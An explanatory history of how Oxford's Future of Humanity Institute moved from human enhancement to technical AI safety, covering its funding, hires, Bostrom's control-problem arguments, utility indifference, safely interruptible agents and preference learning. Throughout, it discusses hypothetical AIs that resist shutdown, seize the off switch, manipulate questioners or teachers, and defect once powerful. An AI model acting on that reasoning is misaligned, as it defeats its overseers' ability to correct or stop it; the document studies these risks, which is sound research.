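# Origins of the Technical AI Safety Group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

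## From the philosophy of existential risk to the control problem, 2005 to 2014

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its staff studied very large questions about the human future, at first mostly through philosophy. By the mid-2010s, some of them were publishing papers in technical AI safety, which uses mathematics and computer science to make AI systems behave as intended, as distinct from work on policy or ethics. FHI hired its first researchers for this work, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the institute famous and large grants followed.

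### Enhancement first

FHI's seed funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. FHI received a small part of it through a new interdisciplinary school, now the Oxford Martin School. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the grant was enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted to hire people who could work in areas that had no clear method yet.

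For its first few years, the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. One of them, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, later wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), which he admits is neither unbiased nor complete. The first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, in which the Oxford researchers studied cognitive enhancement (drugs and other means of improving memory or attention). Staff believed in the topic, and it also brought in money. Sandberg concedes that they did some less relevant research to cover the bills, and that they felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as such. By July 2007 they had written forty journal articles.

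FHI studied catastrophic risks from the start, along with human enhancement and how to reason about such uncertain subjects. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or permanently lose its long-term potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if nobody died of it. In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom had argued that anyone who adds up value across all the people who might ever live should care far more about reducing such risks than about speeding up progress, because delay would lose only a tiny part of the future while extinction would lose all of it. People can worry about extinction without accepting this argument, but it partly explains why people at FHI were willing to spend years studying a machine that nobody knew how to build.

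FHI initially studied AI as one of several global catastrophic risks. Its 2008 conference on these risks covered AI among other topics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI risk, was one of many speakers.

### A chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI soon grew into a research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence*. An FHI study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, discussed the work in progress, and these discussions also led to research papers. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. An early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. By then the enhancement work was winding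 down. Academic debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and the likely effects of enhancement looked minor compared with those of AI.

The more likely cause of this turn is an argument about what a very capable machine would do, whenever it arrived. Ough links the turn instead to the revival of AI research in the early 2010s. The dates in Sandberg's account fit that explanation poorly, because the chapter was already growing before the decade's surprising advances in machine learning. Bostrom's case didn't depend on those advances either, and in the preface to *Superintelligence* he says he is not arguing that a breakthrough is near.

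### Two theses about goals

That argument rests on two theses that Bostrom set out and briefly defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both are about goals, and reinforcement learning gives a concrete example of what a goal can be in a machine. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Through trial and error, it comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward. An agent that plays a video game might have button presses as its actions and the change in score as its reward. The learning procedure doesn't depend on what the number measures, so a programmer could reward the same agent for losing points and it would learn to do that equally well.

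Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one, might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The thesis has marginal exceptions, because a very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis describes what is possible and does not predict what will happen. But Bostrom adds that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values, which is a large part of why the thesis is a cause for worry.

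The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would calculate more of them with more computers, and none after being shut down. If it plans well, it therefore has reason to gather computers and prevent a shutdown. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand would have the same reasons. Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving one's technology.

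The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008, using the term "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the term because it suggests a felt urge, and the argument holds even if the machine fears nothing. Modest goals do not reliably prevent this behavior. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, count them repeatedly, and keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as doing so had no relevant downside for it. The convergence has limits, since expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that have rivals of similar power or lack easy ways to acquire resources.

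### Would a clever machine not know better?

A natural objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a truly intelligent machine would see that counting sand is pointless and that harming people in order to count it is wrong. This objection assumes that there are moral facts, that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to understand them, and that nobody can fully understand them without being moved to act on them. If all three assumptions are true, high intelligence rules out many goals and the thesis is false.

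One answer comes from David Hume, who thought that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not rely on it. Even if moral facts do motivate whoever fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That may be irrational, but it need not make him bad at planning. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 defence of a narrower version of the thesis, Armstrong instead argued that such agents can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run and that can be given essentially any goal.

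The reply succeeds, but because Bostrom defines intelligence without including moral insight, it shows only that amoral superintelligence is possible. Someone who believes in moral facts can accept this and still expect the machines people actually build to acquire moral motives as they develop general understanding. Nobody can settle that by analysing the word "intelligence". For safety, however, this possibility is most of what Bostrom needs, because it means designers cannot count on a competent system to behave well.

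### The control problem

Together, the theses imply that a machine may behave well only because doing so serves its goal. The pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people as long as cooperation brings more digits, then turn against them once it expects to calculate more digits without them. Good behavior in testing is therefore weak evidence of how a machine will behave when it is more powerful.

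This difficulty is central to the control problem, which Bostrom defines in the preface to *Superintelligence* as the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. The book distinguishes it from an older problem, familiar to employers, in which the sponsor of an AI project has to make sure that the developers serve the sponsor's wishes. The sponsor can watch how the developers behave. The developers in turn have to make sure that the system serves their own wishes, and watching how it behaves is not enough. Bostrom also thinks people will probably get only one attempt, since a hostile superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

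The ninth chapter divides the possible remedies into two groups. One, capability control, limits what the system can do. Developers might box the system, reducing its contact with the outside world to a narrow channel, or stunt it by restricting its abilities or its information. They might set tripwires, which are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it breaks a set limit. Or they might arrange its incentives. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent halves the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. A takeover that would yield 1,000 units in twenty steps is worth about 0.001 units to it now, so it has no reason to risk even one unit of present reward on the attempt. Such an agent would also be of little use for long projects.

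That trade-off between safety and usefulness recurs throughout this family of methods, since a system with no influence on anyone is safe but useless. The host of an online reading group on the book remarked in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mainly to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful may meanwhile build an unrestrained one. The host added that this might be too pessimistic, since a restrained system could perhaps help people reach a more stable position.

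Some readers doubted there was a problem to solve. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the same post, thought engineers would simply change the algorithms of any AI whose decisions they disliked, and found it highly improbable that they would build one nobody could alter. Bostrom would have to answer that an AI could resist changes without being designed to, because a planning agent has a reason to protect its current goals, whatever they are. This is a good answer, but it depends on real learning systems coming to act on such reasons, and in 2014 Kelly could fairly have asked for an example.

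Motivation selection, the other family, shapes the system's goals. The system's makers could write the goal or rules down directly, or give the system only small, domestic ambitions. They could start from a system whose motives are already acceptable, such as a copy of a human mind, and make it more intelligent. Or they could specify a procedure for working out the right values and have the system carry it out, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. All of these methods face what the book calls the value-loading problem, which is how to put a human value into a form a machine will act on. Bostrom described it as "a research challenge worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematical talent". A critic whose review appears in *Superintelligence 20*, another post from the reading group, replied that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems facing AI. The critic may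 well be right about understanding, but by the orthogonality thesis a machine could understand human ethics perfectly and have no inclination to follow it.

### How far analysis could go: the oracle

Two years before the book appeared, FHI researchers looked for flaws in one of the AI designs that seemed safest. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. At first sight, this design is an ideal compromise because people make all the decisions and the machine supplies only knowledge.

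The two theses suggest why an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could still be dangerous. Answers influence what people do, so an oracle with its own aims could steer its questioners by choosing what to tell them. An oracle that aimed only to answer correctly would not obviously be safer, because it would have reason to acquire more computers and to get people to ask easier questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed various methods of control and found considerable difficulties even in this narrow case. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

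Verbal argument alone could probably not have established more. A philosopher can show that a safeguard fails by finding one way around it, but failing to find one shows very little, because the AI system is assumed to be better at finding them. Verbal argument also cannot establish how much safer an oracle is, or under exactly what conditions.

### Questions for mathematics and experiment

Shutdown is a clear case. In a 2010 technical report, Armstrong had proposed "utility indifference", a way of making a system indifferent to certain facts about the world. Applied to an off switch, the method compensates the agent so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the switch, and therefore has nothing to gain by guarding it. A verbal description can't establish whether the compensated agent still learns its proper task or acquires some new reason to meddle with the switch,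 because that depends on exactly how it learns and what it maximises. Answering the question requires defining the agent and proving a theorem about it.

Learning human values is another. In a box in the twelfth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a formula for an agent that does not know which goal is the right one, building on a 2011 paper by Dewey. In slightly simpler notation, the agent picks the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

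Σ_w P(w | a, E) × Σ_U P(U | w) × U(w)

Here *w* is a way the world might turn out, *E* is the agent's evidence so far, and *U* is a candidate goal that scores each outcome. P(U | w) is the probability that *U* is the goal people really want the agent to have, if the world is like *w*. Suppose a gardening robot is 80 per cent sure that its owner wants the lawn mown and 20 per cent sure that the owner wants the wild flowers kept. Mowing scores 10 if the first guess is right and −100 if the second is, for an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Asking first takes a little time and scores 9 either way. The robot therefore asks because asking has the higher expected score, and it doesn't need a separate rule to make it cautious.

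However, the formula does not specify how to obtain P(U | w). This requires deciding what in human behaviour counts as evidence of what people want, which is hard because people are forgetful and often act against their own aims. A computer also could not sum over all possible worlds. Solving these problems takes explicit models of how people choose, approximations that a machine can run, and data to test both.

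In 2014, researchers disagreed about how much of this work could usefully be done yet. Yudkowsky wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that the algorithms of the day were too weak to exhibit most of the foreseeable difficulties, which left no way to test proposed solutions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, nevertheless argued in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* for starting at once. They believed that building a safe system requires theory beyond what an unsafe one requires, and that work on this theory can begin before the machines exist. Experiments were limited to the difficulties that simple learning agents could already show.

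## How the technical posts were funded and filled, 2011 to 2016

FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012, while Bostrom was still writing *Superintelligence*. Neither had made a career in academic machine learning. Armstrong, a mathematician by training, had been research director of InhibOx, a drug-discovery company, according to the AI Speakers Agency's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*. FHI had already published his report on utility indifference in 2010, so the 2011 date in Sandberg's history probably marks when AI safety became his job.

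According to TEDxVienna, which hosted one of his talks, Dewey had studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, done research at an Intel laboratory in Pittsburgh and worked as a software engineer at Google. He was also a research associate at MIRI. His 2011 paper, which Bostrom's value-learning formula builds on, came out before FHI hired him.

### The early money

Most of FHI's money in these years came from the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg puts the school's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, and its second grant, for a programme on future technology, at £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. A private donor added £225,000 to the second grant. Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and a few individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg says the school supplied 60 per cent of FHI's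 funding from 2005 to 2016, and Amlin and private donors 20 per cent each. Those shares match the sums above so closely that they must leave out other research grants, including the EU's money for ENHANCE and the American awards of 2015.

Neither the school nor Amlin funded AI safety specifically. The school's technology programme covered surveillance, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as machine superintelligence, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. Dewey held his post in that programme, alongside Carl Frey, an economist known for estimating with Maike Osborne that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk might fail together. Sandberg's caption to a January 2014 photograph of the Amlin team includes a "Stuart",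 almost certainly Armstrong, so one of FHI's technical AI researchers apparently spent some of his time on insurance. Sandberg concedes that the subject was not a natural fit. Still, the school's broad remit probably made it easier for Bostrom to hire people to work on a problem that few grant committees would have recognised in 2011.

By January 2015, before the large grants arrived, Dewey held a fellowship at FHI devoted to AI alone. His full title, as printed in an article he wrote with Russell and Tegmark, was "Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". Tamas is a technology investor, and the Alexander Tamas Initiative was FHI's named programme for AI safety.

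### From a conference to 37 grants

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, where Bostrom gave a talk. FLI then issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. FLI released a longer document on research priorities with the letter. Dewey was one of its principal authors, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015). His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president.

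Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave FLI $10 million for a research programme to build the field of AI safety. FLI asked for proposals for the first $6 million and published a document on research priorities to show applicants what kind of work it wanted. Dewey had helped write the document, and his institute won some of the money several months later.

Applicants could seek either a project grant, for individuals and small teams, or a centre grant, for new centres working on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applied. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, read the first-round proposals with the help of a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The staff concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without funding, and around May they told FLI to expect at least $1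 million more. In late June they attended the review panel's meeting and settled on adding $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest.

The terms of Musk's gift caused part of the shortfall. FLI had to spend the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's money, so each short project the panel chose made it harder to spend the later instalments. Open Philanthropy's contribution got round this restriction, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

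On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in planned grants (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). It later gave the total awarded as $6.5 million (*2015 AI Safety Grant Program*). The individual amounts it published in July were recommendations, so they may not match what each team received.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the outcome but had some complaints about the process. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was then driving much of the progress in AI.

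### Three awards and one technical project

Three of the recommended awards went to people with posts at FHI.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of the three | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | $1,500,000 | 81% | A policy research centre shared with Cambridge |
| Owain Evans | $227,212 | 12% | Learning human preferences from behaviour |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | $119,670 | 6% | Choosing between kinds of AI safety work |

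The awards add up to $1,846,882, which agrees with Sandberg's statement that FHI researchers received $1.8 million. That total is a badly misleading measure of FHI's technical budget, because only Evans proposed to develop and test algorithms. His award, for a project he shared with Andreas Stuhlmüller, averaged about $76,000 a year from 2015 to 2018.

Bostrom's award, the largest in the programme, was for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), which FHI set up with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the application, as summarised in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), the centre would develop policies for governments and industry leaders well before anyone built a superhuman AI. FLI had designed its centre grants for policy and forecasting, so a proposal for a purely technical centre would have had little chance.

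Cotton-Barratt's award is harder to assign to an institution. FLI lists him first as director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, and second under FHI, while the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) counts the award as FHI's. The project was about priorities. Kumar's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016) explains that Cotton-Barratt wanted to model how the value of different safety work depends on when human-level AI arrives and how it is built. Only work done now can help if it comes soon. If it comes late, there is time to develop theory and train more researchers, but work tied to today's designs may prove useless. A funder might well want such a model, but nobody could use it to make a particular machine safer.

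### Technical posts at a policy centre

When it announced SAIRC's grant of about £1 million, the University of Oxford said the money was for "policy and technical research" (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial*, 2015). It added that FHI was already looking for computer scientists and machine learning researchers.

In December, FHI advertised four research posts, and Sandberg (2015) forwarded the advertisement to a mailing list in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*. Three of the posts were at SAIRC: one for AI policy, one for AI strategy, and one for someone who could improve on the proposed solutions to the control problem. The third post required a technical background, for example in computer science, mathematics or statistics, and a solid grasp of current AI research, but experience of AI safety was optional. FHI encouraged people with a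 very strong background in machine learning or mathematics to apply if they were "willing to switch to this subfield". It already had people who could explain the control problem but lacked someone who could work on it as a machine learning researcher.

By the summer of 2016 FHI had hired Jan Leike as a Machine Learning Research Fellow at SAIRC (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016), presumably to fill this vacancy. Leike worked on the theory of general learning agents, and one of his co-authors was Marcus Hutter, who had devised the ideal agent AIXI. That year Leike won the best student paper award at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence for a paper on Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as though it were true. Leike and his co-authors proved that, in the long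 run, such an agent behaves almost as well as possible across a very wide range of environments.

SAIRC had brought Leike, a machine learning specialist, to Oxford, but he moved to DeepMind within months, before the end of the year. He remained an FHI research associate.

Kumar lists further technical work among the grant's results, including Armstrong's paper with DeepMind on interruptible agents, a workshop on the control problem and a project with MIRI on decision theory. This work is much weaker evidence than Leike's post that policy money paid for technical research. Armstrong held an Alexander Tamas fellowship when he presented the paper, so SAIRC may have contributed little to it, and the workshop covered geopolitics as well as value learning. The centre later returned to the purpose in Bostrom's application, and Kumar names an AI governance programme as the main line of research to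 grow out of the centre.

### Evans's route to FHI

Evans came to machine learning through philosophy. He took a first degree in philosophy and mathematics at Columbia University, then spent 2008 to 2015 on a philosophy doctorate at MIT, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His supervisors were Roger White, a philosopher of science, and Vikash Mansinghka, who worked on machine learning. In 2009 Evans co-wrote a paper on inferring people's social goals, such as helping or hindering somebody, from their behaviour.

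From 2013 Evans was also a research assistant on MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project. In probabilistic programming, a researcher writes a program with random steps that could have produced some observed data, and the computer infers the likely causes. If the program models someone choosing where to eat, and the data are the places where they ate, the causes include what they like, what they believe about each restaurant and how well they plan. Someone with this training could start on the value-loading problem without first learning a new field. Evans joined FHI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015, the year of his FLI award.

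Owain Evans's fellowship appears under two names. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, calls him FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow, whereas FHI calls him a Research Fellow of the Alexander Tamas Initiative in its annual review for 2016. He probably arrived under the Amlin title in 2015 and took the Tamas title during 2016. Kumar published on 30 September 2016 but refers to an August 2016 summer school as upcoming, so the title in the text dates from that summer at the latest. FHI finished its review in 2017, after Amlin's funding had ended in 2016. If the first title reflects who paid him, Amlin, a reinsurer, funded Evans, a specialist in human preferences, for his first months at FHI.

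### The group in 2016

FHI grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people, including research associates and support staff, according to its annual review. Few worked on technical AI safety. The review describes work by Armstrong, Evans and Leike, who was on the staff for part of the year, and does not mention Dewey. Several of the year's recruits worked outside machine learning, including a biosecurity specialist, a policy researcher and two philosophers hired to set up a separate institute.

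Evans also ran an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning, and David Abel and Daniel Filan were among FHI's research interns that year. Filan helped to write an online textbook on models of human choice, and John Salvatier, a professional software engineer, worked on its accompanying code. The textbook was partly a recruiting tool. Evans's conference papers were for readers who already knew reinforcement learning, but anyone with some mathematics and programming could follow the textbook. Kumar reports that he and his co-authors had anecdotal evidence that such material drew people into AI safety.

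The group also relied heavily on DeepMind. Researchers from the two organisations met weekly and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar in 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents. Evans then led a discussion of a paper from Russell's group on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants while working with them. These meetings gave a few people in a philosophy faculty regular criticism from machine learning specialists. They also put FHI's researchers in regular contact with an employer that could hire them away, although there is no evidence that Leike left because of the seminars.

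MIRI was the other main partner. In May, ten of its members flew from California to Oxford for a week-long workshop on the control problem. FHI and MIRI then held a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley, which more than fifty people from 25 institutions attended.

The technical operation was still modest. In *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff judged FHI's proficiency in machine learning to be somewhat limited, although they were pleased with its recent hires. FHI believed its comparative advantage lay in AI strategy and planned to put more effort into that in 2017.

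### How much did the book do?

Oxford gave *Superintelligence* much of the credit for FHI's growth. When the university announced the FLI grant, it said the growth followed Bostrom's bestseller, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. The Oxford Martin School mentioned Musk's $10 million in the same sentence as his recommendation of the book. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research, makes the strongest claim, that the book helped increase funding for technical AI safety.

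Universities write such case studies to demonstrate the influence of their research, and the news releases were publicity, so neither is a disinterested source. FLI said instead that Musk decided to give the money after seeing so many leading AI researchers sign the open letter, but FLI had organised the letter and so was also crediting its own work. Musk had praised the book before he saw the letter, and both could easily have influenced him. Better evidence of the book's influence comes from Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who publicly named it as one of the things that convinced him that AI risk was important. He had no need to flatter Oxford, and his organisation paid for part of the 2015 programme and later became FHI's largest funder.

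The book cannot explain the hires of 2011 and 2012, and even in 2015 the new money brought less growth than the announcements suggest. The Oxford Martin School's funding of FHI ended that year, according to the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The school had given FHI about £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The three FLI awards came to about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, for up to three years and partly for Cambridge, so at first they did little more than replace the school's funding.

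## The first technical research: interruptible agents and learning what people want

AI practitioners were sceptical that AI safety contained any real science. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing at them, though they were also interested in the work for its own sake. The strategy was sensible because a reviewer can check a proof about a learning algorithm without holding any view on superintelligence. FHI researchers presented at least three papers at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In one of them, Leike and two MIRI researchers solved an old problem in game theory.

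Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents was the best known of the three. More than a hundred media articles mentioned it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. Its acceptance at a specialist conference is better evidence of what practitioners thought than the press coverage, which a paper about a "big red button" would probably have attracted whatever its merits.

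### Making a machine indifferent

The paper grew out of an idea that Armstrong had worked on for six years. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose aims nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that could plan well would first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to compensate the AI for the explosion and otherwise leave its aims unchanged.

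Suppose the AI has a utility function *u*, which gives every possible course of the world a score, and acts to make its expected score as high as possible. Let X be a chance event that either sets off the explosives (X = 1) or does not (X = 0). For any given history up to that moment, let U₁ be the score the AI expects if X = 1, and U₀ the score it expects if X = 0. Armstrong's new utility function *v* is the same as *u* except in worlds where X = 1. There it is

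v = u − U₁ + U₀

If the AI's expected score is 100 without an explosion and 10 with one, the formula adds 90 to its score in every world where the explosives go off. With *p* as the probability of an explosion, its expected score is then p × 100 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100, whatever *p* is. Cutting the wire would lower *p* without raising the expected score, so it would only add steps that could go wrong. Nobody has to define betrayal or understand what the AI values, because the correction is calculated from the AI's own expectations.

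Armstrong pointed out several ways this could fail. If the AI became certain that X would come out as 1, the formula would require calculating an expected score given an impossible event, which means dividing zero by zero. A machine that rewrites itself might drop the correction, or place a higher value on betrayal in worlds where X never happens. By definition, an indifferent machine gains nothing by either disabling the detonator or keeping it working, so it might wreck the detonator while doing something else.

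Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) applied the idea to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may have a reason to manipulate its teachers, because some of the values they could give it would serve its current values better than others. An agent that is indifferent to which values it is given has no such reason.

### The robot in the rain

These methods compensate an agent for a single foreseen event. A robot that is still learning its job may face hundreds of interruptions, and each one can affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6. It can also go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1, because the owners care more about that job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it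 indoors before it has earned anything. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records does not reliably solve the problem, because a robot trained only on the remaining trips might learn, for instance, that it never rains. Orseau and Armstrong instead redefine interruption. The button makes the robot switch temporarily to another rule of behaviour, such as "turn round and go in", rather than having someone pick it up. In the data the robot learns from, turning back then looks like its own choice.

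Whether this helps depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms, and both keep a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the value of what comes next, and the algorithms differ only in how they measure that second part:

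- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

This example treats each trip as a single job and ignores discounting. Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or turn back, worth 0. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, so it values going outside at 0 + 1 = 1. This is higher than the 0.6 for staying indoors, so the robot goes out. The button has made the robot turn back on half its trips, but this doesn't affect the estimate because turning back was never the best action. Sarsa averages over what the robot did, so it values going outside at 0 + (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.5, and the robot stays indoors.

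Q-learning gives the right answer here only because the interruption counts as the robot's own action. If a person carried the robot inside, half of its trips would offer no chance to carry a box, and Q-learning would arrive at 0.5 as well.

### What the theorems guarantee

The formal definition begins with a base policy, which is how the agent behaves when left alone. At each moment *t*, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t × I(h), and otherwise follows its base policy. Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, and I(h) is the designers' rule for when to interrupt, which equals 1 if, for example, someone has pressed the button. The number θ_t, between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the agent obeys interruptions.

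The base policy is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 for which the following gap shrinks to zero over time:

(value of acting optimally from now on) − (value of following the base policy from now on)

Both values start from the situations the interrupted agent has actually reached and assume no further interruptions. So however often people have stopped the agent, it comes to act as though nobody will ever stop it again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between the two values shrink to zero.

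The limit θ_t is necessary because an agent that always obeyed might never discover what happens past the point where people stop it, so the agent has to ignore some presses of the button early in training. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, it ignores one press in ten in a situation it has visited 100 times, and one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. Designers can scale these fractions down, but not to zero.

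Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent can receive a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where it is never interrupted, or 1 per step by moving to a place where an interruption can force it to take a worthless action. When at least half of the interruptions take effect, Sarsa learns to avoid them by staying where the reward is 0.9. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When it updates its table, it uses an action drawn from its base policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

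These proofs assume a finite environment, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely many times. They also assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That assumption fits poorly with one use Orseau and Armstrong suggest for the button, which is stopping a robot before it does something irreversible. The proofs also assume that someone has already written the correct reward function, so they don't address the value-loading problem.

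A further theorem, which does not assume a finite environment, shows that an idealised agent that no computer could run can satisfy the weaker definition in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Orseau and Armstrong offer this agent as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The example refutes the claim that every extremely capable agent must resist. But it gives little reassurance about an ordinary planner that predicts the effects of its off switch and counts them as a loss, because that planner does not meet the definition.

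Ignoring future interruptions is sometimes the wrong behaviour. If the owners switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it ought to leave its work in a safe state beforehand, but a safely interruptible robot plans as if it will not be switched off. Orseau and Armstrong left this case open. They also did not know whether their method extends to algorithms that search for good policies directly, without a table of values.

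MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called the result "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility", which means building an AI that accepts correction. That seems fair, since Armstrong's earlier work had adjusted what the agent maximises, while this paper showed that the choice of learning rule also matters and that one widely used rule was already suitable.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

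Evans worked on how a machine could find out what people want, a problem that Orseau and Armstrong had assumed away. This had also been the subject of his MIT thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behavior to infer which rewards it is pursuing. The usual methods assume that the agent picks the best action, apart from random slips.

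But people's mistakes follow patterns. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A program could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

One such pattern is hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a person discounts a future reward by dividing its value by one plus the delay before it arrives. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 to someone and a café meal is worth 8, and the café is two steps past the doughnut shop.

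| Steps to the doughnut shop | Pull of the doughnut | Pull of the café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 8/7 = 1.14 |
| 3 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| 2 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 8/5 = 1.60 |
| 0 | 5/1 = 5.00 | 8/3 = 2.67 |

This person sets out for the café and changes their mind two steps short of the doughnut shop. With exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, the preference would never reverse. An algorithm that assumes perfect planning uses only where the walk ended, and after a few such walks it infers that the person prefers doughnuts.

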